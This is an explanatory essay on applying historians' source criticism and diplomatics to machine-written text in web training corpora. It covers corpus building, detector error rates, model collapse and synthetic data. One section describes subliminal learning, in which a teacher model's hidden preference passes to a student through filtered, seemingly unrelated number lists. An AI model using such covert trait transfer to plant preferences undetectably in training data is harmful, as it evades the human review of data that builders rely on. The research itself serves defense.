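# Telling Human Sources from Machine-Written Text on the Web: Source Criticism for Training Data

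## The problem of origin and the questions a critic asks of a source

Source criticism is the procedure historians developed, working on charters, chronicles and letters, for deciding what a document is, where it comes from and how far to believe it. It is now useful in machine learning because developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots, mostly on web pages, and language models have written or revised a growing share of those pages. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, put that share at about 24 percent in August 2026, up from almost nothing before 2022.

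A pretraining corpus is the large body of text on which a developer first trains a model. Machine-written text is text that a language model generated or substantially revised, and it is one form of contamination when it appears in a corpus unlabelled. The labels are missing because most web pages never had them, and because the usual way of building a corpus removes much of the evidence someone could use to infer them later. De Boer and Stork (2024), in *Hybrid Intelligence for Digital Humanities*, argue that generative models make source criticism more important, and ask how a system can act responsibly when it relies on untrustworthy sources.

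### The delivery-app whistleblower

In early January 2026, a Reddit post accused an unnamed food delivery company of rigging its app against customers and drivers. The writer, using a new account, claimed to be a software engineer about to quit. The post included details that suggested inside knowledge. It said that drivers who accept every three-dollar order at ten at night get a high "desperation score", and that the software then stops showing them the well-paid orders. The post received 86,000 upvotes. Jones (2026) reports in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* that some news outlets lent the allegations credibility.

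Technology reporter Casey Newton wrote to the account and recounted the exchange in Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*. The supposed engineer sent a photograph of an Uber Eats employee badge and, the next morning, an 18-page technical paper marked "Confidential", with charts and formulas. Newton at first believed the paper was real. Then Google's chatbot Gemini detected the invisible watermark that Google's image tools add in the badge photograph, and a former engineer at a ride-hailing company pointed out mistakes in the paper. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the correspondent said goodbye and deleted the messaging account.

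The post itself is harder to assess than the badge and the paper. Its writer often misspelled words in private messages but made no such mistakes in the post, and Reddit readers noticed the same difference between the post and the replies underneath it. A model may have written the whole post or tidied up a person's draft. Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam* reports that the technology site The Verge ran the 586-word post through eight tools. Five rated it likely machine-written, two rated it human, and one was inconclusive. No outsider knows how much of the post a person wrote.

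A pretraining corpus would have kept only the text of the post, but almost everything that helped Newton was outside it: the age of the account, the misspelled messages, the watermark in a picture, and the refusal to give a name.

### How a corpus is made, and what drops out

Corpus builders use different tools and work in different orders, but the main steps are much the same. To illustrate them, we can follow a hypothetical web page that reprints the whistleblower's post in full, with username, date and comments.

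The first step is the crawl. A crawler is a program that fetches pages by following links, and the non-profit Common Crawl publishes its results as dated snapshots, each also called a crawl. Visokay and colleagues sampled 71 of them. The record is most detailed at this step. It includes the page's address, the capture date (when the crawler stored its copy), and the server's response headers, which sometimes give a date of last modification. It also includes the page's code, with every link and any hidden fields for author and publication date. But a crawl records a page at only one moment, so it doesn't show that the page was edited the day before or that a comment was deleted the day after.

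The next step, text extraction, removes most of the evidence of origin. Extraction software discards the code and keeps what it identifies as the main text. It is meant to remove menus and advertisements, but it also removes link targets, pictures, hidden fields and often the byline, the printed date and the comments. A cryptographic signature over the original file cannot verify the extracted text, because the signature covers the file's exact bytes and extraction changes them. On the reprinted page, extraction would probably remove the new account's odd username and the badly spelled replies but keep the polished post.

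Builders then filter the pages. One program guesses the language of each page, and rules remove pages that are very short, repetitive or full of symbols. Many builders add a classifier that scores how closely a page resembles prose they consider good. These filters delete whole pages, so a critic loses the surroundings of the pages that remain, such as the rest of the site or the same writer's worse pages. A filter that favors fluent prose is unlikely to remove fluent machine-written text. In the Reddit case, such a filter would have scored the post higher than the replies that exposed its writer.

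Then the builder removes duplicates. Software compares pages by the short runs of words they share and keeps one page, not necessarily the oldest, from each group of near-copies. That page's address and capture date then represent the whole group. Unless the builder keeps a log, the number of copies and the order in which they appeared are lost.

The last step is mixing. The builder decides how much web text, code and book text to include, shuffles the documents, splits them into tokens (words or pieces of words) and packs these into sequences of equal length. Addresses and capture dates may survive in a separate file, as they do in some published corpora, but in an ordinary training run the model receives only the text.

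There are good reasons for every step. A model learns very little from navigation menus, and duplicates waste computing time. But because of the order of the steps, anyone who asks about a document's origin after the mixing has mostly its wording to go on, unless the document still has a pointer to its crawl record.

### Four questions that come apart

A primary source is a text produced by someone with direct knowledge of what it reports, or produced as part of the act it records, such as a contract or receipt. *Introduction to the Study of History* (Langlois and Seignobos, 1898), a manual by two French historians, explains direct knowledge using the example of an earthquake. A person who is present knows the earthquake directly. Someone who arrives later knows it indirectly, from the cracks and ruins or, once these have gone, from a witness's description. A blog post by a resident who felt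 the shaking is therefore a primary source for the earthquake, but an article that summarises ten such posts is not, even if it is careful.

With any page that looks like testimony, people tend to ask a single question, whether it is "real". There are four questions in there:

- Who or what produced the text?
- When?
- Has anyone altered it since?
- Is it true?

The first three questions concern authenticity. A document is authentic if it is what it claims to be and nobody has altered it. The fourth concerns reliability, the degree to which a reader can trust a document as a statement of fact. The old cases that Langlois and Seignobos collected show that an answer to one question rarely settles another.

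The nineteenth-century forger Vrain-Lucas offered a collector signed letters supposedly written by Cleopatra, Vercingetorix and Mary Magdalene. A human wrote them, but the stated author, date and content were all false. The poem *Philomena* is genuinely medieval, but copyists attributed it to Saint Bonaventura, who certainly did not write it. The work of Einhard, a ninth-century chronicler, carries the right author and century, but it includes passages borrowed from the Roman biographer Suetonius that have nothing to do with the ninth century.

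Machine-written text varies in the same way. A model that turns a harbour's tide table into sentences can get every tide right. The fake Uber paper was false as a whole, but it referred to "Greyballing", and Uber did once have a secret tool called Greyball for hiding from regulators. So a text isn't necessarily false because a model wrote it, and a corpus builder who deletes every machine-written page will delete some accurate ones and keep human forgeries and mistakes.

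Machine authorship undermines a claim to be a witness. A language model was not in the earthquake and never worked at the delivery company. If it writes a first-person account on request, the account is not a primary source for the event, even if it happens to be correct. It is a primary source for what the model writes, just as the fake Uber paper is one for the history of hoaxes. A witness may also dictate to a model or use one to translate, and the text then conveys the witness's knowledge in the model's words.

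### External and internal criticism

Historians divide these questions between external and internal criticism. In *Lehrbuch der historischen Methode und der Geschichtsphilosophie*, a German textbook first published in 1889, Bernheim (1903) uses external criticism to decide whether a source is admissible as historical testimony, and internal criticism to determine whether the events actually took place. Langlois and Seignobos make much the same distinction in more practical terms. External criticism means examining a document's writing, language, form and source to restore its text and find its origin. In internal criticism, the historian starts from what the author said and asks what the author meant, whether the author believed it, and whether that belief was justified.

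The border between external and internal criticism is not fixed. In its example of a medieval papal charter, teaching material from the FernUniversität in Hagen, a German distance-learning university, puts the parchment, ink and seal under external criticism and the deciphering of the script under internal criticism, whereas Langlois and Seignobos count handwriting as external evidence. Where the border falls matters less than the order of work, in which the critic finds out what a source is before arguing about whether to believe it.

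External criticism applies fairly well to web pages. A critic can ask where a page came from and whether its language fits its supposed date without assuming anything about the mind behind it. Diplomatics, the study of the form, making and transmission of documents, supplies many of the tests.

Internal criticism is harder to apply. Langlois and Seignobos describe it as reconstructing a chain of acts that begins with a fact the author observed and ends with the manuscript, and they rely on analogies from human psychology. The critic asks whether the author had a reason to lie and was in a position to see the event. When a model has written a page from a one-line request, the chain begins with the request and whatever the model learned from earlier text, rather than with an observation of the event. Asking whether the author was sincere is then useful only if the question is about the person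 who made the request and published the result.

A 2025 case shows that questions about payment details and interviewees can reveal more about a text's origin than analysis of its wording. Wired published a feature by a freelance writer who had accepted edits promptly and pleasantly. Talking Biz News' *How Wired got duped by an AI freelancer*, drawing on the magazine's own explanation, recounts that the writer then could not supply enough information for the payments system and insisted on PayPal or a check. An editor became suspicious and ran the story through two detection tools, which both rated it likely human. Wired removed it anyway. Tobitt (2025), in *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*, reported that most stories under the same byline described named people whose details the trade publication Press Gazette could not verify online.

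A language model can learn grammar and style from anonymous pages, and from false ones. Langlois and Seignobos's judgement that a document of wholly unknown author, place and date is "good for nothing" is therefore too strong for training data, though it is about right for a historian in search of facts. The historian's standard applies when the corpus is supposed to supply knowledge of what happened, or to contain nothing later than a given date, or when an auditor wants to count how many independent sources support a claim.

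Langlois and Seignobos thought extreme distrust almost as harmful as credulity. Their example was Père Hardouin, who attributed the works of Vergil and Horace to medieval monks. Other overconfident critics condemned genuine documents as spurious, the kind of error called a false positive in testing.

### What a flag is worth

A detector is a program that scores a text for signs of machine authorship from its wording alone. Its sensitivity is the share of machine-written texts it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of human texts it wrongly flags. A corpus builder most wants to know how likely a flagged page is to be machine-written. That depends on both rates and the base rate, which is the share of machine-written pages in the collection before any testing.

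An imaginary detector with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 2 percent checks two sets of 10,000 pages. Machine-written pages make up 1 percent of the first set and 24 percent of the second, which is the share Visokay and colleagues estimated for the crawlable web in August 2026.

| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 24% |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written pages | 100 | 2,400 |
| Human-written pages | 9,900 | 7,600 |
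| Machine-written pages flagged | 90 | 2,160 |
| Human-written pages flagged | 198 | 152 |
| Flags that are correct | 31% | 93% |

Both columns use the same detector. More than two-thirds of its flags in the first pile are mistakes, because human pages are so much more common there that wrongly flagging 2 percent of them produces more flags than correctly flagging 90 percent of the machine-written pages. If *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the false-positive rate and *p* the base rate of machine-written pages, the share of correct flags is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

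The same arithmetic makes the detector's totals inaccurate. In the first pile it flags 288 pages, or 2.9 percent, nearly three times the true share. In the second it flags 2,312, slightly fewer than the true number. If a builder used a detector tuned on the web of 2026 to clean an archive of pages from 2015, most of the pages thrown out would therefore be human writing.

Real detectors also have no single pair of error rates that holds for every kind of page. Visokay and colleagues compared two open detectors, Pangram and Binoculars, and found that Pangram produced fewer false positives on .gov and .edu sites but more on .com sites. A rate measured on one kind of page may be wrong for another.

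### Mixed authorship

Many pages do not belong in either of the table's two rows. A person may write a page and have a model correct the spelling or smooth the sentences. Someone may write in Portuguese and publish a model's English translation, or give a model a page of notes and ask for an article. At the far end of the range, a person types one line and posts whatever the model returns. No natural point along that range separates human text from machine text.

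Some scholars already combine human and machine writing. *The AI-Augmented Research Process* (Henriot, 2025), a historian's account of research on three Shanghai merchants, describes using language models to help draft, revise and translate text, and checking the output by hand. Henriot recommends disclosing this use in print and gives a sample note for an abstract that a model drafted and the author then reviewed and revised. That abstract counts as machine-written under the definition above, but Henriot is still responsible for its claims.

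Older documents raised a version of this problem. Langlois and Seignobos distinguish interpolations, which are words inserted into an author's text, from continuations, which later writers added at the end, usually without marking where their additions began. If the contributors had strong personalities, analysis of style separates their work cleanly. If the whole is in "a level, colourless style", the joins are hard to see, and they advise the critic to admit it. A model that revises a whole page can produce the same uniform style and remove the joins entirely.

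Outsiders may then have only a detector's score and a writer's denial to go on. *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?* (Dupré, 2026) reports that a detector marked over 70 percent of an opinion essay as likely machine-written. The essayist denied using a model at all and said the piece had gone through several rounds of revision with the newspaper's editors. The score cannot settle the dispute, and even a correct score would not show whose argument it was.

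It helps to ask separately who supplied the information and who supplied the words. Langlois and Seignobos made this distinction for plagiarism. If a book from 1890 copies one from 1850, the earlier author is the guarantor of the copied parts. A perfect detector of machine-written text would flag an earthquake survivor's account that a model had translated, even though the survivor is its guarantor. It would pass an invented whistleblower's story that a person had typed out unaided, even though no witness is behind it.

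The published totals depend on the same choice. Visokay and colleagues count pages with text "generated with or revised by" a language model. Their 24 percent therefore includes pages that a person wrote and a model edited, and is not an estimate of how many pages lack a human author.

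## What unlabelled machine text does to models trained on it

Visokay and colleagues point out that because developers train on the web, earlier language models increasingly shape the style and norms of newer ones. The best-known fear about this loop is model collapse, in which each generation of models learns from the output of the last and gets worse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes two stages. In early collapse, a model loses the rare events in the tails of a distribution. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

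### How rare events disappear

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents and one of them describes a village festival. A model that has learned the corpus perfectly will write about the festival in one of every thousand documents, on average. If the next model is trained only on 1,000 documents drawn from the first, the chance that none of them mentions the festival is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If none does, no later model in the chain can produce documents about it. In general, an item with probability *q* has a (1 − *q*)ᴹ chance of being lost in one generation when *M* documents are sampled.

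More common items drift too. A topic found in ten of the thousand documents will almost certainly survive the first round, but it may come back in seven or fourteen, and the next model learns that chance share as if it were the true one. A share that reaches zero stays there. Shumailov and colleagues show that if the sample size is fixed and no other data enters, all the documents must eventually become the same.

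This statistical approximation error would disappear with an infinite sample. Other errors compound it. A model may be too simple for its data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two humps, and the training procedure may have its own biases.

### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

The bell curve, or Gaussian, gives a formula for the loss of variety. Start with a curve of variance σ₀², draw *n* numbers from it, and calculate their mean and variance. Then draw *n* new numbers from a bell curve with those values, and repeat. With the usual unbiased estimate, each generation multiplies the old variance by a random factor:

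σ²ₜ₊₁ = σ²ₜ × χ²ₙ₋₁ / (*n* − 1)

Here χ²ₙ₋₁ is a chi-squared variable, a random quantity whose average is *n* − 1. The factor therefore averages exactly 1, and it might seem that nothing should shrink. But rises and falls don't cancel when they multiply: a 10 percent rise followed by a 10 percent fall leaves 99 percent. The logarithm of the factor averages about −1/(*n* − 1), so after *t* generations the variance in a typical run is roughly

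σ₀² × exp(−*t* / (*n* − 1))

With 100 samples per generation, a typical run keeps about 36 percent of its variance after 100 generations and 0.6 percent after 500. The average across runs does not shrink, because a few runs have very large variances. If the fitter divides by *n* instead of *n* − 1, as the maximum-likelihood method does, the average shrinks too, to σ₀²(1 − 1/*n*)ᵗ. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) plots such chains for bell curves and biased coins, also with 100 samples per generation.

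The mean also drifts, and its expected squared distance from the true mean grows by σ₀²/*n* in every generation. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance goes to zero with probability 1 and that the expected distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the growing distance comes from the drift of the mean, though a casual reader could easily attribute it to the vanishing tails.

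Larger samples slow collapse. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) treat it as a random walk and prove that preventing it requires the sample to grow every generation, and faster than linearly if the estimate is unbiased. For a bell curve, the total drift of the mean is σ₀² times the sum of 1/*n* over all generations, where *n* is each generation's sample size, and that sum grows without bound if *n* grows only linearly.

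### The 2024 experiment

Shumailov and colleagues also tried this with a language model. They fine-tuned (further trained) OPT-125m, a small Meta model with 125 million parameters (adjustable weights), on a set of Wikipedia text called wikitext2. They then cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block with another 64. They trained the next generation of the model on these continuations, which formed a dataset the same size as the original.

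Shumailov and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts real text. Fine-tuning on the real text reduced it from 115 to 34. They reported that performance fell "from 20 to 28 perplexity points" when they kept no real text for later generations. Schaeffer and colleagues read the published curves as showing that perplexity rose, partly recovered, and levelled off 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's. When Shumailov and colleagues mixed in a random 10 percent of the original data at each generation, the damage was minor.

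In the sample outputs, the first model continued a passage on medieval church towers with muddled sentences about architecture, while the ninth generation responded to it with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models also wrote text that the first model would never have produced, so errors accumulated while variety shrank.

Some of the decline probably comes from the team's use of beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so removes unusual wording faster than random sampling does. The model was also tiny by current standards. The result shows that the mechanism works in language models, but it's poor evidence for how fast it would work on the web.

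### What changes when the human text stays

In the general setup of Shumailov and colleagues, each new training set can mix output from the newest model (share α), data from the previous generation (β) and original human data (γ). Their theorems set β and γ to zero (*Author Correction*, by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025), fixed a misprint in this line, which had α in place of β). So the theory describes a world in which the latest model's output replaces the whole web after each round of training.

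Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, dropped the deletion. They trained a series of small models, of 9 to 125 million parameters, from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. After each round they sampled a new set of stories as large as the original. In one arm the new set replaced the old data, and in the other they added it to everything that had come before. Replacing the data made prediction error rise round after round. Adding to it left the error level or slightly lower, for every model size they tried. (The "real" data here came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment tests whether a fixed original survives, whoever wrote it.)

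The models trained on accumulated data saw more data, which could have explained the difference. The team therefore ran a third version that replaced the data but let the synthetic set grow to the same size as the accumulated set. Performance still declined, but more slowly.

They also worked out a simple case exactly. A linear model with *d* inputs learns from *T* examples with noise of variance σ², and then supplies the labels for the next round. If new data replaces old, the error after *n* rounds is

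σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1) × *n*

If the data accumulates, the *n* becomes 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*², which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. This is because round *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the data, so its noise shifts the model by 1/*i* as much and contributes 1/*i*² as much to the squared error. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's.

| Rounds | Replace, fixed size | Replace, growing size | Accumulate |
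|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.645 |

The assumption that developers delete all earlier data is plainly the less realistic one, since old crawls still exist and developers still use them. But a bounded error can still be disappointing. In the last column, the model's error after a hundred rounds of additional data is about 63 percent higher than after the first round. With a hundred rounds of fresh human data, it would have fallen to roughly a hundredth of its first-round value.

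Developers can't train on all the data that accumulates. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the case where developers sample a fixed amount from the growing pile, and report that error appears to stabilise, although nobody had proved it. According to *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), repeated training stays within a bounded region if the ratio of human to synthetic data is above a threshold. Developers whose pages aren't labelled as human or synthetic have to estimate that ratio.

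### Collapse has eight definitions

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce collapse, and *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof that as little as 0.1 percent can stop generalisation from improving. That finding and the result of Gerstgrasser and colleagues could both be true, because extra data can stop helping a model while its error stays within bounds.

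Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of collapse, including error that grows without limit, any increase in error at all, and the disappearance of rare data. They conclude that error is unlikely to grow without limit under realistic conditions, but that rare data will be lost, though how much and how quickly is unclear. Two of the four authors had also worked on the accumulation experiments, so they aren't independent judges, but their conclusion about rare data is more credible because it goes against their general argument.

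They estimate that, in the document-sampling case above, the expected number of generations until everything is identical is proportional to the sample size times the entropy, a measure of variety, of the original data. For a corpus the size of the web, that means trillions of models. But a corpus can lose things that only a few people wrote down long before it collapses completely. The village festival had a 37 percent chance of disappearing in the first generation.

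When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated their experiment with models that generate faces, the models trained on accumulating data kept large differences such as gender but no longer seemed to produce details like glasses. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) reports a more serious case, in which models were trained repeatedly on generated clinical notes. By the third generation, stock phrases outweighed usable medical content in discharge instructions for intensive-care patients, and perplexity on real clinical text had risen more than eightfold. Those training conditions are harsher than the web's, where old human text remains available. A hospital could come closer to them if its staff draft notes with a model and its developers then train on those notes.

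### Synthetic text made on purpose

Meanwhile, developers deliberately generate huge amounts of training text, and it helps the models trained on it. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison so far in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026). They had small language models rewrite web pages in different formats. For each format, they trained a new 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original web text, and averaged its scores on twelve benchmarks (standard tests).

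DCLM, a strong filtered web corpus, scored 13.77. Pages rewritten as mathematical word problems scored 15.31, as tables 14.83, as question-and-answer lists 14.45 and as tutorials 14.30. Pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia scored 13.14, below DCLM. A better choice of rewriting model raised the table score to 17.18. Rewriting models larger than about a billion parameters gave little or no further benefit for most formats.

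Without the original text, tutorials scored 12.32, two points below the mixture, although word problems lost almost nothing. Scores peaked when synthetic text made up 60 to 80 percent of the mix. Even then, the rewritten formats did worse than DCLM on tests of everyday common sense, which Niklaus and colleagues attribute to rewriting making the language less varied. They also say that some of the gain on other tests may come from the rewritten text's resemblance to those tests, since a model trained on questions and answers gets practice in answering questions.

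Variety in the generated text mattered more than following instructions perfectly. The rewriting model Qwen 3 followed the word-problem instructions perfectly in a sample of its output, but in a larger sample, 7,619 of 10,000 documents began with the same word, "Problem". SmolLM2, another rewriting model, gave a complete solution only 68 percent of the time, yet models trained on its output did better. Checking quality one document at a time could therefore lead to choosing the wrong generator.

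This kind of synthetic data differs from contamination mainly in that the builder knows the source page, instruction and model behind every rewritten page. The builder can also set the proportion of synthetic data, test a small model on each batch and delete any batch that turns out badly. In Langlois and Seignobos's terms, the source page is still the guarantor of the information. An unlabelled page from a crawl may contain the same sentences, but the builder doesn't know what it was based on or whether a thousand other pages came from the same prompt.

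### When nobody knows which examples are synthetic

*Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) studies contamination in this stricter sense. In each round, a learner receives new examples. A share α of them comes from its own previous model, and the learner cannot tell which. The simplest task is to estimate an average. The ordinary method weights all examples so far equally, and with purely human data its error after *t* rounds is proportional to 1/*t*.

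Up to α = 1/2, the error still shrinks at that rate, apart from a constant factor. Above 1/2, it shrinks like 1/*t* raised to the power 2(1 − α). If three-quarters of each round is synthetic, the exponent is 1/2, so a hundred rounds reduce the error about tenfold instead of a hundredfold. At α = 1, the error levels off at the same π²/6 that Gerstgrasser and colleagues found.

Once contamination is heavy, giving early data more weight works better than weighting all data equally. With α = 1, a learner that uses only the first round beats one that averages all the data. Amin and colleagues prove that giving extra weight to early data also helps at some levels of contamination below 1. The learner needs to know when an example arrived, but not who wrote it, so a capture date is worth keeping even when authorship is unknown.

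Classification can fail more badly. Amin and colleagues construct a simple problem, finding the cut-off point between two classes on a line, and show that picking the rule that best fits all the data can permanently stop improving once α passes one half. They also give other algorithms whose error goes to zero at any level of contamination. However, the proofs ignore how much computation the algorithms need, and the setup has a single learner contaminated by its own earlier models. A web corpus contains the output of many companies' models, and its builder has no copy of most of them.

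Visokay and colleagues measured the share of machine-written pages at 24 percent. That is below one half, but it offers little reassurance because the theorem covers much simpler problems than language and the share varies across the web. Another option is to clean the data first, and *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) proposes a detector for this.

### More computing power, less filtering

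The need for filtering may be temporary. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept 2.1 percent. Small models did better when trained on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered sample if they trained for long enough.

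They then added documents whose words they had shuffled, amounting to several times the original sample. Large enough models still caught up with models trained on the clean sample, and in most cases overtook them. Shuffled text keeps some information, since a sentence about the capital of France still has "France" near "Paris". Extrapolating from a range of sample sizes, they project that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would beat applying a standard filter at around 10³⁰ computing operations, about 2,000 times as many as in the largest training run they cite.

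The collection ends before 2023, so Mohri and colleagues expect it to contain little machine-written text, and they say it is unclear whether more would do harm. Their explanation of why a large model can handle bad data gives a reason to doubt that it would handle machine-written text as well. They suggest that the model processes bad data separately from good data, and their mathematical model assumes that the two are perfectly distinguishable. A fluent page with an invented fact is harder to distinguish from good data than shuffled words are, and they accept that a model shown enough pages naming Copenhagen as the capital of France would learn the wrong capital. In a brief check of Common Crawl, also limited to the web before 2023, they found far more documents supporting the answers to exam questions than contradicting them.

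### Traits that pass through unrelated text

An experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025) raised a different concern. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the procedure. A "teacher" model is instructed to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes any answer containing anything except numbers. A "student" model trains on the remaining numbers without seeing the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats far more often than it did before training.

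Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the teacher and student sharing a base model. If both start from the same weights, a training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's on any subject also tends to make the student more like the teacher in general. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) examines the idea in a small network for reading handwritten digits. The teacher learns the digits and also has three spare outputs with no meaning. The student trains only on the spare outputs, using images of random noise, and is then tested on digits. The paper attributes the transfer to the common starting weights, which give both networks the same internal coordinates.

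*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the models' starting weights, training corpus, size and architecture, and found that teacher and student need not share any of them for transfer to occur. A builder therefore can't worry only about text from models closely related to the one in training, as that account would suggest. Transfer between different models can, however, work better in one direction than in the other.

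Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. Most experiments on open models use LoRA, which saves computation by freezing a model's weights and training a small add-on. With an add-on of one size, a model's rate of naming wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 percent. The effect weakened with smaller or larger add-ons, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights, as pretraining does. It also largely disappeared when they removed the short standing instruction that had come before every training example. Their students learned from 10,000 examples by one teacher model with one strong preference, whereas a crawl mixes text from many models. The risk to an ordinary web corpus is therefore unproven. But where the effect occurs, reading the text won't reveal it, because the numbers contain nothing about cats. The builder would need a record of which model wrote the text.

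### Does origin matter in itself?

One view is that a builder should consider the quality of a text and ignore who wrote it. The rewriting experiments and the filtering results partly support this view. A worked calculation, like the harbour's tide table, is right or wrong regardless of who worded it.

"Quality" usually means a score for a single document, but some of the losses are only visible across a whole collection. Each of the 7,619 documents that began with "Problem" might have passed inspection. A thousand competent summaries of the same three articles might all pass, while the only post about the village festival fails because it is clumsily written. Shumailov and colleagues add that low-probability events are often the ones relevant to marginalised groups.

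Testimony is hard to judge by quality because the wording of a good eyewitness account doesn't show whether there was an eyewitness. If a model invented the account, a reader can't correct the error by checking the reasoning. Judging text by quality rather than origin therefore seems largely right for mathematics, grammar and explanations of well-documented subjects, as long as somebody monitors the variety of the whole collection. But the value of reports of events, and of knowledge that few people have recorded, depends partly on where the text came from.

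Shumailov and colleagues expected developers who had crawled the web before language models became popular to have an advantage, and called for companies to share information about the origins of text. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the leading laboratories already hold such early data. Those data preserve the record up to about 2022, but anyone who wants eyewitness accounts of later events, such as an earthquake in 2026, has to find them among newer pages.

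## Judging a document by its form and chain of custody

Anyone looking for trustworthy accounts among recent web pages has much the same problem as European monasteries in the seventeenth century. The monasteries' claims to land and privileges rested on charters that were often hundreds of years old. Some were forgeries, and nobody alive had seen any of them written. Diplomatics began as a way to decide which charters to believe.

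### Mabillon's two hundred documents

As the archival scholar Duranti explains in *Diplomatics* (1989), people in the ancient world accepted a document as authentic because a temple, public office or archive had preserved it, so some people began to deposit forgeries there. Justinian's sixth-century law code introduced rules for recognising forgeries, but only for documents of its own time.

In 1675 Daniel van Papenbroeck, a Jesuit who edited lives of the saints, published general principles for testing old parchments. He then applied them to a charter of the Frankish king Dagobert I and wrongly declared it a forgery. His mistake discredited all the charters of Dagobert's dynasty, the Merovingians, most of which were held by the Benedictine monastery of Saint-Denis. Jean Mabillon, a Benedictine who had come from Saint-Denis, answered in 1681 with *De re diplomatica*.

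Mabillon sorted about two hundred documents into broad categories and compared their material, ink, language, script, punctuation, abbreviations, formulas, signatures and seals. A critic with enough genuine examples from one place and period could see what was normal there, and a feature that looked suspicious in isolation might turn out to be ordinary.

In the nineteenth century, Theodor von Sickel narrowed the comparison to documents from a single chancery, the office that wrote a ruler's documents. Julius Ficker noticed that some documents had dates that did not fit their place of issue. He explained this by distinguishing when an act took place from when someone wrote it down, so such a mismatch does not prove forgery. Web pages can have similar mismatches. A post about a wedding may carry the date of the wedding or the date when the couple wrote about it.

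### How an examination proceeds

The fifth article in Duranti's series, *Diplomatics* (Duranti, 1991), sets out a fixed order for examining a document, from the document itself to the circumstances that produced it. The examiner begins with six external elements: the medium, script, language, special signs, seals and annotations. The medium alone can indicate a document's purpose. *Why a world gone digital needs archival theory more than ever before?* (Duranti, 2022) gives the example of medieval papal documents, where white, almost transparent parchment suggests a grant of privilege and yellowish parchment an executive order.

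Annotations are the marks offices add to a document as it passes through them, such as registry numbers, dates of receipt and notes of forwarding. Duranti considers these annotations the most useful external element of modern documents because they show how a document came about and who has held it since.

Most formal documents have an internal structure made up of an opening that names the parties, a central text that states the act, and a closing that validates it. Duranti shows this with a United States patent of 15 March 1898. The opening names the United States of America and addresses everyone who may read the document. The text states the circumstances, starting with "Whereas", and then makes the grant, starting with "Now therefore". The closing mentions the seal, gives the place and date, and ends with two signatures and the signers' offices.

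The examiner then identifies the persons, the act and the procedure. The patent's author is the United States, its writer is the Assistant Secretary of the Interior, and its beneficiary is Reinhard Hoffmeister of Vancouver. The Commissioner of Patents countersigned it. Because the patent concludes a procedure, an examiner who knows the earlier steps knows which other papers should exist, beginning with an application.

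Diplomatics distinguishes the author of a document, who issues it, from the writer, who puts its content into words. If a city council publishes a notice drafted by a language model, the council is still the author. The notice is authentic and will pass every test of form. Diplomatics can establish that the council issued it, which is often what a reader needs to know, but not who or what chose the words.

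### Reliability, accuracy and the archival bond

An authentic record can still be a poor guide to the facts. In *Reliability and Authenticity*, Duranti (1995) argues that a record's reliability depends only on how complete its form is and how strictly its makers controlled the procedure of creating it. In one example, a manager sends an employee two memos. The manager signs the first and sends it through the records office, but emails the second straight to the employee without copying the records office or requesting a receipt. Both memos are originals, but a reader can act on the first and should verify the second.

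Nothing done after a record is created can improve its reliability. If nobody controlled how a message was written, an electronic seal or time stamp can make it authentic but not reliable.

Accuracy is a further property, which slides by Duranti (2010) define as the degree to which information is precise, correct and free of error. A weather station's logbook can be authentic and reliable but inaccurate. It is authentic if it is the station's own log and nobody has changed it, and reliable if a trained observer filled it in on schedule. But if the thermometer read two degrees too high, every temperature in the log is wrong.

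The archival bond links a record to the others from the same activity. *Making Better out of Technologies*, a paper on digital records, describes it as a "network of relationships". A court judgment, for example, belongs with the original claim, the hearing notices and any appeal. On paper, the bond is implicit in the folder where a clerk filed the judgment, but in a digital system somebody has to write it into the metadata. The research project InterPARES Trust quotes Duranti as saying that without the bond there is no record at all.

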